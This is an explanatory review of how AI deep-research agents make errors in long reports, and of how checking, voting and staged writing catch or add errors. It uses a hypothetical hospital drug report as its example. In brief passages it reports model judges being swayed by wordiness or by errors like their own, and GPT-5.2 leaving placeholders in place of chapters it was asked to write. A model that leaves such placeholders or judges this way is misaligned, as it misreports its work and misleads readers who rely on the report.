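A report can do what the user asked and still have weak evidence. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 360 reports from nine research systems on the same 40 questions. GPT-5.5 scored each report separately on how well it answered the request, its evidence, its reasoning and its readability. Gemini Deep Research, running Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 81 out of 100 for answering the request but only 46 for evidence and 36 for reasoning. Kimi's reports were the most readable, but ChatGPT Deep Research had the highest evidence score, almost ten points above Kimi's.

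Evidence was also the quality on which the automated judge agreed with people least often. When people compared 80 pairs of reports, the judge's verdict matched theirs on which report was better overall in 69 cases, but on which had better evidence in only 47. The judge could look up important claims on the web, but including the results in its scores didn't change how often it agreed with people overall. Wu and colleagues also deliberately made 40 reports worse, and the judge recognised only 19 of them as worse.

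*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on whether a reader can follow and check a report's argument. Its eight criteria include whether sections contradict each other, whether the evidence is sufficient, and whether the report explains how the evidence leads to its conclusion and states that conclusion's limits. Three trained people compared pairs of reports on each criterion. These comparisons show which report argues better, but not how many contradictions a typical report contains.

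Zhao and colleagues also tried to fool model judges. They found that ready-made judges often favoured wordy reports, and that judges using a reasoning mode could overlook a broken link between a claim and its support. *ReportLogic* deliberately doesn't assess whether claims are true, so a drug report that argues carefully from a false rate of liver injury could score well, while a list of correct but disconnected facts would score badly.

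The error rates from these studies can't be combined into an overall rate. *DRBench Pro* (2026) cautions that benchmarks differ in their settings, model versions and definitions. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) states that earlier benchmarks for open-ended reports used metrics based on their creators' experience or knowledge.

### Which errors would a second draft repeat?

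None of these results shows how often a second report on the same question would repeat the first report's errors. *DRACO* graded each report five times, which measures the judge's consistency. Wu and colleagues compared one report from each of nine systems and did not track which false claims recurred. The table therefore gives predictions, based on how each error arises, of whether two drafts that the same agent writes independently would both contain it.

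| Error | Would a second draft repeat it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invented web address | Probably not | The model may make up a different address each time |
| Dead link to a page that once existed | Often | Both drafts may use the same outdated search index |
| Misread number | Probably not | The slip is often random, unless the source is confusing |
| False claim from a popular source | Usually | Both searches are likely to find that source |
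| Citation that doesn't support its claim | Sometimes | The model may mix up its notes, or a misleading snippet may fool it twice |
| Lost qualification | Often | Both drafts may rely on snippets that leave out the same details |
| Omission | Depends on the cause | A page that the search engine ranks low stays hidden, but a fact left out by chance may return |
| Contradiction between sections | Probably not in the same place | It depends on how each draft words separate sections |
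| Weak inference | Often | The model may make the same reasoning mistake again |

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* gives some indirect evidence for the first row. It found that invented academic references often didn't recur across a model's three runs. The study tested references to publications, so web addresses may behave differently.

Two drafts will often lose the same qualification even if they err independently. If an agent drops qualifications from 60% of its conclusions, two independent drafts will both do so for a given conclusion 36% of the time. If both drafts rely on the same misleading snippets, this could rise to 60%. A draft from a different system may help, since the rate of dropping material qualifications ranged from 27% to 93%. But two systems that read only the opening lines of the same trial report could still miss the same exclusion. Giving the second call the full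 text would address that cause.

Testing these predictions would require running one agent several times on the same question and counting which errors recur. Wu and colleagues' 360 reports could provide a first estimate of which errors recur across different systems, because all nine systems answered the same questions. Tracing a repeated error to a shared snippet would also require the agents' logs. Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of the 24 autonomous research systems they examined had released the logs or random seeds needed to reproduce a run.

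## What does a separate checking step catch, and what does it miss?

If every draft of the drug report repeats an outdated claim, comparing the drafts won't reveal it. The hospital committee could add a checker instead. Four kinds of check are common, and they differ mainly in what the checker sees:

- In self-review, the model that wrote the draft rereads and revises it.
- In cross-model review, a different model reads the draft.
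- In claim-by-claim questioning, a model answers a separate question about each claim without seeing the draft.
- In a grounded check, the checker compares each claim with outside evidence, such as a trial report.

The first three can run without any outside evidence, using only what the models learned in training.

### How far repeated checks can go

Suppose the report has 300 claims and 15 of them are false. The checker makes the same error as the writing model on six of the false claims, so it never flags them. It catches 80% of the other nine, and it wrongly flags 5% of the 285 true claims.

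One pass catches 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 errors and leaves 7.8. A second pass leaves 6.4 if it has an independent 80% chance of catching each remaining error that the checker doesn't share. In the table, a claim counts as flagged if any pass flags it.

| Passes | Errors left | True claims wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 14 | 34% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 28 | 24% |
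| 3 | 6.1 | 41 | 18% |

More passes cannot bring the count below six errors, because the checker accepts those false claims as correct every time. Only new evidence can expose them. If, after one pass, someone looked up the unflagged claims in the trial reports and caught 80% of the 7.8 remaining errors, fewer than two would be left.

After one checking pass, about two-thirds of the flagged claims are true, so deleting everything flagged would remove 14 true claims along with seven false ones. Deleting only the claims flagged in both of two passes would cut the number of true claims removed to less than one, but it would leave 9.2 errors.

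The assumption that passes are independent is optimistic, because a model that misses an error on the first reading will often miss it on the second for the same reason.

### A model rereading its own draft

Self-review seemed to do more harm than good on reasoning problems in 2023. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models solve a problem, write feedback on their own solution and answer again. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often looked relevant, and being asked to find problems may have pushed the model to switch to one.

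Some earlier studies reported gains from self-correction because they used the answer key to stop revising as soon as an answer was right. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on school mathematics, but a user who already had the answers would not need the model. Another study put clearer instructions in the feedback prompt than in the original request. When Huang, Chen and colleagues moved those instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8% on a constrained writing task, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

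Results with newer models are more favourable, but they depend on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models without outside feedback and found that self-review improved the pooled results on every benchmark. The largest gains came from a logic puzzle that involves finding true/false values to satisfy a long formula, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% on these puzzles, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

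Self-review helped much less on expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%, because it corrected wrong answers on 10.6% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%. It lost more than a quarter of its originally correct answers this way. On the multiple-choice part of a reasoning test, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed right answers to wrong ones on 13.25% of the questions, and its score fell by half a point. Across that test's subtasks, self-review helped more where answers were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65).

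These comparisons set two or three calls against one, so some of the gain may come from the extra calls rather than from reviewing. Stav and colleagues also didn't test long-form writing. Their results suggest that a model rereading the drug report could find percentages that don't add up, or two sections that give different maximum doses. It can't find out by rereading alone whether the drug's label warns of liver injury.

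Better models may not make self-review more useful. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, but it compared only a few older models. It suggests that the stronger model's errors are more fundamental. Gemini's gains in Stav and colleagues' tests were also small, though its high starting scores on some tasks left little room to improve. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes self-correction as contested and says it works best with reliable feedback from outside the model.

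### Giving the draft to a fresh reader

A model may be able to recognise an error but fail to point it out when it appears in the model's own work. The software around a model labels each piece of text by its source, such as the model's own reasoning, a user's message or stored memory. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the wrong step word for word under a different label.

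Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected the wrong arithmetic when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but explicitly rejected it 87% of the time when the software also presented the claim as stored memory. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 53% to 93%. At least one label clearly increased the rejection rate in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each.

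Some of this increase must come from singling out the wrong claim, since the model no longer had to find it. In a further test with Qwen2.5-72B, Chen, Su and colleagues attributed part of the effect to singling out the claim and part to the label. Final answers didn't become more accurate, because models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. Flagging matters more in a report, because readers will still see an error that the model doesn't mention.

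This is a reason to review a draft in a new call that presents it as someone else's text. However, the prompt shouldn't describe the draft as reliable. Models adopted incorrect outside claims at most 3.3% of the time, but they lost this resistance when told to trust the claims without checking.

A fresh call to the same model has the same misconceptions. A different model may not share all of them, but models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Model judges also give inflated grades to models whose errors resemble their own. In the worked example, switching to another company's model might reduce the six shared errors to four, but probably not to zero.

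### Microsoft's Critique and Council

In Critique, a feature of Microsoft Copilot's research agent, Researcher, one company's model reviews a report that another company's model wrote. According to the announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), the reviewer also assesses how reliable the sources are, then writes an improved version of the report.

Critique scored 7.0 points higher on *DRACO*, the expert-checklist benchmark, than Perplexity Deep Research running Claude Opus 4.6. The two products also differ in their models, search tools and prompts, so this gap doesn't isolate the reviewer's effect. In the announcement's more informative comparison, with Researcher using a single model, Critique gained 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. If both comparisons use the same scale, more than half of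 the lead over Perplexity probably came from something other than the reviewer.

Even the second comparison doesn't show that the reviewer has to come from another company. gauravanand gives no result for having the first model review its own draft in a fresh call, or for using the extra calls to search more. Microsoft also produced the figures itself, using GPT-5.2 as the judge. *DRACO*'s accuracy score mostly rewards stating expected facts, so a reviewer could raise it by filling gaps without removing any false claims.

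Council keeps a GPT report and a Claude report side by side and leaves the checking to the reader. A separate judge model writes a summary that compares the two and lists what only one of them found. Neither model revises its report in response to the other. If one report gives the rate of dizziness as 2.1% and the other as 21%, the committee knows to look it up. But if both repeat the outdated claim about pregnancy, the summary will list it as a point of agreement.

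### Asking about one claim at a time

Claim-by-claim questioning hides the draft from the model that checks it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, set out four steps:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the draft's facts.
3. It answers the questions.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

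In one example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago, so the final list did not include her.

The researchers varied what the model could see in step 3. The table shows results for biographies written by Llama 65B, an open-weight model from 2023. Another model checked the facts against retrieved text.

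| Method | Supported facts | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Each question answered in a separate call, without the draft | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| The same, plus a separate comparison of each answer with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Multiplying the two columns gives roughly nine supported facts and seven unsupported ones in the average draft. By the same estimate, the best method kept nearly all the supported facts and removed about half of the unsupported ones. A simpler version, tested on questions that asked for a list of names, answered all the checking questions in one call without seeing the draft. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

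#### Why a short question can get a better answer

A model can state a fact correctly in a short answer but get it wrong in a longer text. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 600 topics. Each model answered five factual questions about a topic separately, then answered all five in one longer response. Almost every model was more accurate when it answered the questions separately.

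In the longer responses, accuracy fell steadily from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. The later questions may have been harder even on their own, which would explain part of this drop. Errors also came in runs. After three wrong answers in a row, the next was right only 24% of the time, compared with 57% after four right answers. Ul Islam and colleagues take this to mean that each error makes the next more likely. But half of their topics were popular and half obscure, so a run of right answers may simply mean that the model knew the topic well.

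Asking a separate short question about each fact can correct only some of the errors in a long response. For nearly every model, the short and long answers were both right or both wrong on 73% to 78% of the facts, and more often both wrong than both right. Suppose that out of 100 facts, a model gets 33 right both ways, 43 wrong both ways, 16 right only when asked separately, and 8 right only in the long response. The short answers would correct 16 of the 59 errors in the long response, but they would also contradict 8 facts that were correct. Comparing the answers might still detect some of the other 43 errors, because the short and long answers could be wrong in different ways.

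Dhuliawala and colleagues report a larger difference on lists of people born in a given city. Only about 17% of the names Llama listed were right, but it correctly answered about 70% of the separate questions about individual names. The two tasks differ, though, because recalling one person's birthplace is easier than thinking of several people born in the same place.

The wording of the questions also matters. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the names in the final answers were right after the model answered open questions, compared with 19% after yes/no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim stated in a yes/no question, whether or not it was true. The committee's checker should therefore ask what percentage of patients had dizziness, without mentioning the draft's figure.

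These checks used only the model's own knowledge. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the method may confirm a wrong answer when the model has no outside data. If the model learned that the drug is safe in pregnancy, it will probably repeat that claim however carefully the software hides the draft.

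### Checking against evidence

The program that tests whether cited web addresses work is a simple grounded check. Deciding whether the scientific literature supports a claim is much harder, even for specialists.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims from research agents' reports. The specialists chose questions in fields where they had published, then checked the reports they felt most confident about. About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by altering a real sentence, for example by dropping a qualification or reversing cause and effect.

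Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. This figure mainly reflects how often they caught planted errors, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims were false. Their accuracy on an ordinary mix of claims could be quite different.

#### Auditing disagreements

The researchers then used a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. A software agent checks every claim and compares its verdicts with the current answer key.
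2. Where they differ, the agent submits its own verdict and evidence.
3. A specialist compares this with the existing reasoning and changes the key only if the agent's case is stronger.
4. The researchers score the agent against the revised key.

The specialists labeled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly when they worked alone. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9% as they audited three progressively stronger agents. Seeing the same claims repeatedly may also have helped.

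Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues break down where the improvement came from. Their percentages match the first audit, and the table converts them into numbers of claims.

| Before the audit | Claims | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist and agent both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the specialist right | 23 | 19 |
| Only the agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists began with 87 correct verdicts and the agent with 104, but together they reached 115. The specialists adopted most of the agent's good corrections and rejected most of its bad ones. But the audit fixed none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong, because they had no disagreement to settle.

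Agents could also do the auditing. When one agent audited another's work, the result was more accurate than the original. It made little difference whether the stronger or the weaker agent did the auditing, so Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the available evidence limits accuracy more than the auditor's skill does. But all three agents ran on OpenAI models, so they may have shared errors that this test couldn't reveal.

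#### An agent that reads the documents

Two of the three agents were versions of DeepFact-Eval, which the researchers built. It reads the whole report for the context of a claim, searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It then writes follow-up questions about details the summaries left out, and either searches again or gives a verdict with reasons. For a claim about liver injury, a follow-up question might be which patients the trial excluded.

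The table compares checkers running GPT-4.1 on 621 claims. The researchers counted both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. The third column is estimated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Checker | Accuracy | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (reads search snippets) | 55.9% | about 80% | 59% | negligible |
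| GPT-Researcher (general research agent) | 69.1% | about a quarter | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | about three quarters | 12% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | nearly 60% | 11% | $0.21 |

Of the two older tools, SAFE rejects a claim when the snippets don't confirm it, while GPT-Researcher accepts almost any claim on a related topic. At these rates, SAFE would flag about 170 of the drug report's 285 true claims, and DeepFact-Eval would flag about 34. Checking all 300 claims with DeepFact-Eval would cost roughly $350, or $63 if it checked them in groups of ten.

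The real rates for a drug report would differ, because the researchers selected important and risky claims and added the altered ones. Even without the altered claims, 27% of the test claims were unsupported. The comparison also favours DeepFact-Eval, because its own proposals helped revise the answer key.

#### What this means for answer keys

If specialists working alone miss many errors, some of the mistakes that benchmarks record are errors in the answer key. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues examined the cases in which DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the labels of two older benchmarks. After they removed faulty labels and ambiguous claims, DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench. About two thirds of its apparent errors were therefore problems with the benchmarks.

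These corrected scores may be too high, however. Auditing only the disagreements between the agent and the key can turn apparent errors into right answers, but it misses claims where the two agree and are both wrong. Estimating how many there are would require rechecking a random sample of the agreements.

The same uncertainty affects any benchmark whose labels come from one round of human checking. A checker that scores 85% may be better than one that scores 88%, if the second scores higher only because it has learned to make the same mistakes as the human labelers. The problem is worst for the strongest systems, which may make fewer errors than the labels contain.

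### Why a correct flag need not give a better report

When a checker finds an error, research agents usually correct it, but they often damage other parts of the report in the process.

In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had five research agents revise their own reports. The agents received three kinds of feedback: a note about a missing piece of content, a request to change the format (such as by adding a summary), and a bare instruction to reflect on the report and revise it. A model then scored each report against a checklist written by experts. The table shows averages for the five agents. A checklist item is "damaged" if the report had fully or partly covered it and it scored lower after the revision.

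| Feedback | Requested change made | Covered items damaged |
|---|---|---|
| One missing piece of content | 92% | 31% |
| A change of format | 93% | 21% |
| "Reflect and revise" | no specific request | 13% |

If a report covers 20 items and the committee asks for one more, the agent will usually add it, but about six of the original 20 will score lower. Some of these drops may come from inconsistent scoring by the judge. Overall coverage changed less than the drops would imply, because revisions sometimes added useful content nobody requested. One agent, DR Tulu, damaged 23.5% of its covered items after content feedback, but its coverage changed by only −2.7 to +2.5 points across three sets of questions. The agents seem to have rewritten much of each report rather than editing the relevant passage.

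General self-review didn't help much. Only LangChain's agent clearly improved its coverage after it reviewed its own report, by 3.6 points. Perplexity's Sonar agent dropped every citation from its report in 68% of cases.

Specific requests also made citations less reliable. After OpenAI's agent added missing content, the share of its cited claims that the sources supported fell by 10 to 17 points. Repeated revision could also undo earlier corrections. After the first request, Sonar's report met 90% of what users had asked for. By the fourth version, it met only 66% of all the requests made so far. Agents did less damage when they received several requests at once, so the committee should probably collect its corrections before asking for a revision.

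Chen, Li and colleagues tried two remedies. One turned the feedback into a detailed edit plan, and the other handed the revision to a separate model with web search. With content feedback, revision by the separate model damaged 10.7% of the items covered in OpenAI's reports, down from 29.6% without it. But citation support fell 30 points from the original report, compared with 22 points without the separate model. The tests used fairly small models, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini, so stronger ones may revise more carefully.

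Editing a text to fit its sources can also change its intended meaning. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an editing model, EFEC, that raised the score for attribution to sources by 12.9 points but preserved the original intent in only 16.0% of cases. An editor could turn an unsupported sentence about liver injury in older patients into a well-supported one about liver injury in general. The new sentence would pass a grounded check, but the committee would lose the information it needed about older patients.

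Correcting a report can introduce new errors, and even a low rate of these can cancel out the benefit of checking. In the worked example, one pass caught 7.2 errors. Suppose the software corrects all of them but rewrites the whole report, introducing an error into 2% of the roughly 271 true claims that the checker did not flag. That adds 5.4 errors, leaving 13.2, compared with 15 before the check. At a rate of 2.7%, the rewrite would add about as many errors as it removed.

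The committee's software could avoid most of this damage by replacing only the flagged sentences and copying the rest unchanged, which ordinary code can do without a model. It would also have to find every other place that uses the corrected fact. Otherwise, the chapter on side effects may give the corrected rate of dizziness, 2.1%, while the summary still gives it as one patient in five.

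## When does splitting the work into small parts prevent errors?

Writing a report involves many chains of steps, where each step uses the result of the one before. To state how often the drug causes dizziness, the hospital committee's software has to find the right trial, open the right table, read off the number of affected patients, divide it by the right total and copy the result into the text. If any wrong step ruins the result, a chain of n steps that are each right with probability p succeeds with probability p^n. The same formula gives the chance that a report of n independent claims has no errors. A chain of five steps that are each right 98% of the time succeeds about 90% of the time, but a chain of a thousand steps almost never succeeds, even if each step is right 99% of the time.

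Splitting the steps among several calls doesn't change the formula, because a single call that writes the whole report has to get the same steps right. But splitting can raise p, because each call has less to read and only one thing to do. It also lets the software repeat or check a step before the next one builds on it.

### Do errors build up at every step?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to applying p^n to every token a model writes. Most tokens, such as the "of" in "12% of patients", are easy to predict from the words around them. They cite a study in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended much on distant context. If k of the n tokens are decisive in this sense, they estimate the chance of a correct text as:

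(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here e_key is the error rate for decisive tokens and e_non is the much lower rate for the rest. If each of the 1,000 tokens in a text has a 1% error rate, the chance that the whole text is correct is 0.004%. If only 90 tokens have that error rate and the others are always right, the chance is 40%.

However, a fixed share of decisive tokens would only slow the decline. A text of 10,000 tokens would have 900 of them, and its chance of being correct would be about 0.01%. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that the number of decisive tokens grows more slowly than the text and may stop growing, because even a book depends on a limited number of critical decisions. They base this hypothesis on other researchers' results and acknowledge that k and the two error rates still need to be measured together on one benchmark.

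The objection helps identify which steps should get extra calls. Suppose the drug report's 300 claims all follow from 20 decisive choices, such as which trials to include and which patients to count. If each choice is right 99% of the time, all 20 are right 82% of the time. But decisive choices are probably harder than average, and if each is right 95% of the time, all 20 are right only 36% of the time.

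### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested how far splitting can go when a single mistake ruins the result. The test used Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

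To have a 90% chance of finishing 20 disks without a mistake, a model would have to make no more than about one error in ten million moves. Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, gets there with a much less accurate model:

1. A call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. It returns one move and the position that results.
2. The software discards the response if it is too long or breaks the required format.
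3. The software repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other.
4. It passes the winning position to the next call.

The strategy is to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk.

#### How the number of votes grows

Suppose a call gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping all the right and wrong votes produces a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one, so the vote picks the right answer with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). For s steps, the chance of no error is:

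(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

If p is 99.9%, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The table shows the smallest lead that gives at least a 95% chance of completing the whole puzzle.

| Accuracy of one call | 10 disks (1,023 steps) | 20 disks (about a million) | 30 disks (about a billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 99% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
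| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The required lead in votes, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so making the task a thousand times longer adds only one to three votes to the lead. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) calls on average, where p is the probability that a call is correct. That is roughly three calls when p is 99.9% and k is 3. The total number of calls therefore grows in proportion to s × ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps.

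These savings depend on keeping the steps small. If each call had to make 1,000 moves and got each one right 99% of the time, only about one response in 23,000 would be entirely right. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the expected cost would also be about 23,000 times as high for the same k. With 100 moves per call, it would be 2.7 times as high.

#### What happened in the full run

Meyerson and colleagues measured several models on a sample of steps and used the formula to estimate what each would cost. They chose GPT-4.1 mini with k = 3. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors per step but would have cost more. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B would have been the cheapest, but the service hosting it was less reliable. GPT-4.1 mini then completed all 1,048,575 steps without an error.

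Discarding suspicious responses seems to have reduced errors that several calls shared. The error rate was around one in 1,000 for short responses but rose to about one in ten beyond roughly 700 tokens, so the software rejected anything over 750. One long response treated a covered disk as free to move, identified a conflict between this and the instructions, and then repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

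Long or badly formatted responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but accepting them made errors more likely to fall on the same steps. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole run. Both were wrong on many more steps when the software accepted long responses and repaired faulty formatting. An earlier test had suggested that errors were independent, because two runs over the same 10,000 steps had no errors in common. But each run probably contained only ten or twenty errors, so the test could easily have missed a few unusually difficult steps.

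The most difficult step took 18 votes before the right answer pulled ahead. The prompt listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and some responses mistook the bottom disk of one peg for the top one, so they moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. Two wrong responses made this move but recorded different positions afterwards, so the software counted them as different answers.

### Which parts of a report fit this method?

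A short program can solve Towers of Hanoi without any language model. Meyerson and colleagues used it to test whether models can carry out a known plan, and the puzzle has four properties that made this possible:

- The researchers knew the steps in advance and could put the strategy in every prompt.
- Each answer was short, so software could count identical ones.
- The disks' positions and the previous move told the next call everything it needed to know.
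- The right answer was more common than any wrong one, even on the hardest step.

A model writing a report usually has to plan the steps as well as carry them out. Meyerson and colleagues tried a version of MAKER in which calls also proposed and voted on ways to split up a problem. With enough votes, it solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But splitting up a multiplication incorrectly usually gives a wrong product, whereas an outline for the drug report could omit overdoses and still look sensible to every call that voted on it.

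Votes are easy to count if the answer is a percentage, a date, or yes/no, but not if it is a paragraph. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. That would bring back the matching errors that occur when software merges drafts claim by claim.

A report also has no equivalent of the disks' positions, a short description that contains everything the next call needs. A chapter on kidney disease may depend on a footnote in a trial report or a definition three chapters earlier. If the software passes everything on, each call has as much to read as a single call would, but a shorter note may leave out the footnote or definition that the chapter needs.

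The last property is the hardest to guarantee. Suppose 60% of calls repeat the outdated claim that the drug is safe in pregnancy and 40% give the right answer. A vote with k = 3 picks the right answer 23% of the time, and with k = 10 only 2% of the time.

Reading figures out of trial reports comes closest to meeting all four conditions. If the drug report needs 300 figures and a call reads each one correctly 98% of the time, reading each figure once gives a 0.2% chance of getting them all right. Voting with k = 3 raises this to 99.7% and takes about three calls per figure. But if three of the figures come from a confusing table that most calls misread in the same way, those three will probably stay wrong however large k is.

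### Does writing in stages give a better report?

*DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared writing a long report in one pass with writing it in stages. For each of 96 published survey articles, mostly in computer science, models wrote a similar survey using the sources the article had cited. A judge model checked each new survey against about 200 items, adding a point for each correct item, deducting a point for each wrong one and giving zero for omissions.

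In the single-pass method, one call wrote the survey from short summaries of the sources. The staged method used the same summaries but divided the work:

1. The model planned the sections and decided what each should contain.
2. For each section, it chose the most relevant sources, read their full text and took notes.
3. It wrote the section from the plan, the notes and the sections already written.
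4. It joined the sections and polished the whole text.

The table shows how each score changed when the staged method replaced a single pass. The structure score measures whether the model followed instructions such as sorting methods into given categories. Precision appears to be the share of checklist items mentioned in the report that were correct.

| Model | Overall score | Structure | Precision |
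|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3 → 17.3 | 11.4 → 16.0 | 69.5 → 90.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.8 → 35.5 | 23.3 → 27.5 | 79.9 → 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.4 → 30.4 | 27.0 → 27.0 | 79.8 → 91.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.3 → 33.3 | 36.1 → 26.2 | 85.5 → 95.3 |

For every model, the staged method more than halved the share of mentioned items that were wrong. Coverage was still poor, and no model's overall score reached 40, while the original articles scored 96.

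Zhang and colleagues conclude that staged writing also helps models follow structural instructions, but GPT-5.2's structure score fell by ten points. The final polish caused part of the drop, because in 37 of the 96 tasks GPT-5.2 left out chapters and wrote placeholders such as "Content unchanged from draft Section II". On the other 59 tasks, its structure score was still only 28.4, although those tasks may have differed in difficulty.

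The gains can't all be credited to splitting the work, because the staged method also used the full text of important sources, while the single pass used only summaries. Full documents can help without any splitting. In Singha Roy and colleagues' tests, giving research agents full documents made them less likely to overstate their conclusions. A fairer test would supply the single pass with notes taken from the same full texts.

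#### Writing chapters in parallel

Zhang and colleagues' method writes sections in order, so each call can include the earlier sections. *SearchArt* (Mei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent from Huawei that writes its chapters at the same time. A planning stage searches the web, stores the evidence and builds an outline with citations. A separate call then writes each chapter and is given only the user's request, that chapter's part of the outline and the evidence cited there. A final call joins and polishes the chapters, and ordinary code produces the reference list.

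This saves time and keeps irrelevant material out of each call. It also keeps a mistake in one chapter from spreading to the next, which can happen when calls write the chapters in order. But the calls don't have access to one another's work. Five chapters of the drug report might each introduce the same trial, or the dosing chapter might give a maximum of 40 mg a day while the kidney chapter gives 20 mg. Both doses could be right for different patients, but the reader would see a contradiction.

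Ten chapters form 45 pairs that could conflict, and the final call has to find the conflicts while polishing the whole text. In *SearchArt*'s design, that call works from the chapter drafts, so if two chapters give different doses, it may not be able to tell which is right. Mei and colleagues don't compare writing chapters in parallel with writing them in order. Their agent scored 52.6 on a report-writing benchmark, compared with 44.7 for the model it started from, but they credit the improvement to training.

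### Which stage makes the mistakes?

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced unsupported claims and citation mistakes through three open-source research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each system, some agents search and summarise, others write research notes, and a main agent assembles the report.

The researchers compared each agent's sentences with the material it had received. A sentence counted as a mistake if the material didn't support it, if it relied on material without a citation, or if the agent had dropped any necessary citations. The table shows the share of sampled sentences or extracts with a mistake, based on 20 research questions.

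| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting passages from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Summarising one page | not tested | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarising several pages together | 62.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Drafting the report's chapters | not tested | 61.6% | not tested |
| Assembling or editing the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

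Agents made far fewer mistakes when they worked on one page at a time than when they combined sources. TrajectoryKit gives the clearest comparison because it runs the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, at every stage. Its mistake rate rose from 14.9% for page summaries to 92.5% for the final report. AI-Q and MS-Agent use stronger models for the final stage, which may explain why their rates fell there.

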